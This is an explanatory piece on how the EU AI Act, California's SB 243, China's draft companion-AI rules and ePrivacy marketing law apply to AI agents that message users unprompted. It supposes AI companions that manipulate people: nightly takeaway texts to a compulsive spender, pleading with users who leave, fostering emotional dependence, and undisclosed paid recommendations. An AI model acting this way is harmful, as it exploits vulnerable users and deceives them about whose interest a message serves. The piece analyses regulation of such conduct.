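The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

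These bans apply whoever starts the conversation, so they can cover unprompted messages, but most messages that annoy people would still be legal. A text that gets a tired person to order one takeaway probably wouldn't cause the significant harm the ban requires. The case would be stronger against an agent that sent such texts every night to someone with a compulsive spending problem, particularly as the Act covers harm that accumulates over time. A tactless message about someone's step count falls outside the ban because it isn't manipulative.

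California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours during continuing use that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The law therefore requires one kind of unprompted message, but it doesn't limit how often a chatbot may write first. An app that texts a teenager for two minutes every evening would never have to give the three-hour reminder. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed this provision.

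It is also unclear whether the law covers assistants such as dots. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A dot could arguably fall on either side, because it is a named, fuzzy character that remembers its user's life but also does work such as chasing invoices.

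In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage people emotionally. The draft barred providers from designing services to create emotional dependence or replace human company, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Services offering emotional companionship had to give people an easy way to leave and could not obstruct them. This would cover a companion that pleads with someone who says goodbye. The draft would be harder to apply to a companion that lets the person go and texts them the next morning, unless a regulator could show that the texts were designed to create dependence.

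Older rules on marketing deal more directly with the first message. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a company generally needs a person's prior consent to send them marketing by email or text. It may market similar products to existing customers without that consent, but they must be able to opt out. Britain has equivalent rules.

An agent that reports a price drop may be doing what its user asked, or it may be advertising. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has partnered with British companies including Tesco, John Lewis and the price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket. If a partner paid for customers referred by an agent, a text recommending that partner would look much more like marketing. Users could tell the difference more easily if the text disclosed the payment. It would also help if they could refuse paid suggestions without losing other alerts, such as a warning about their rent.
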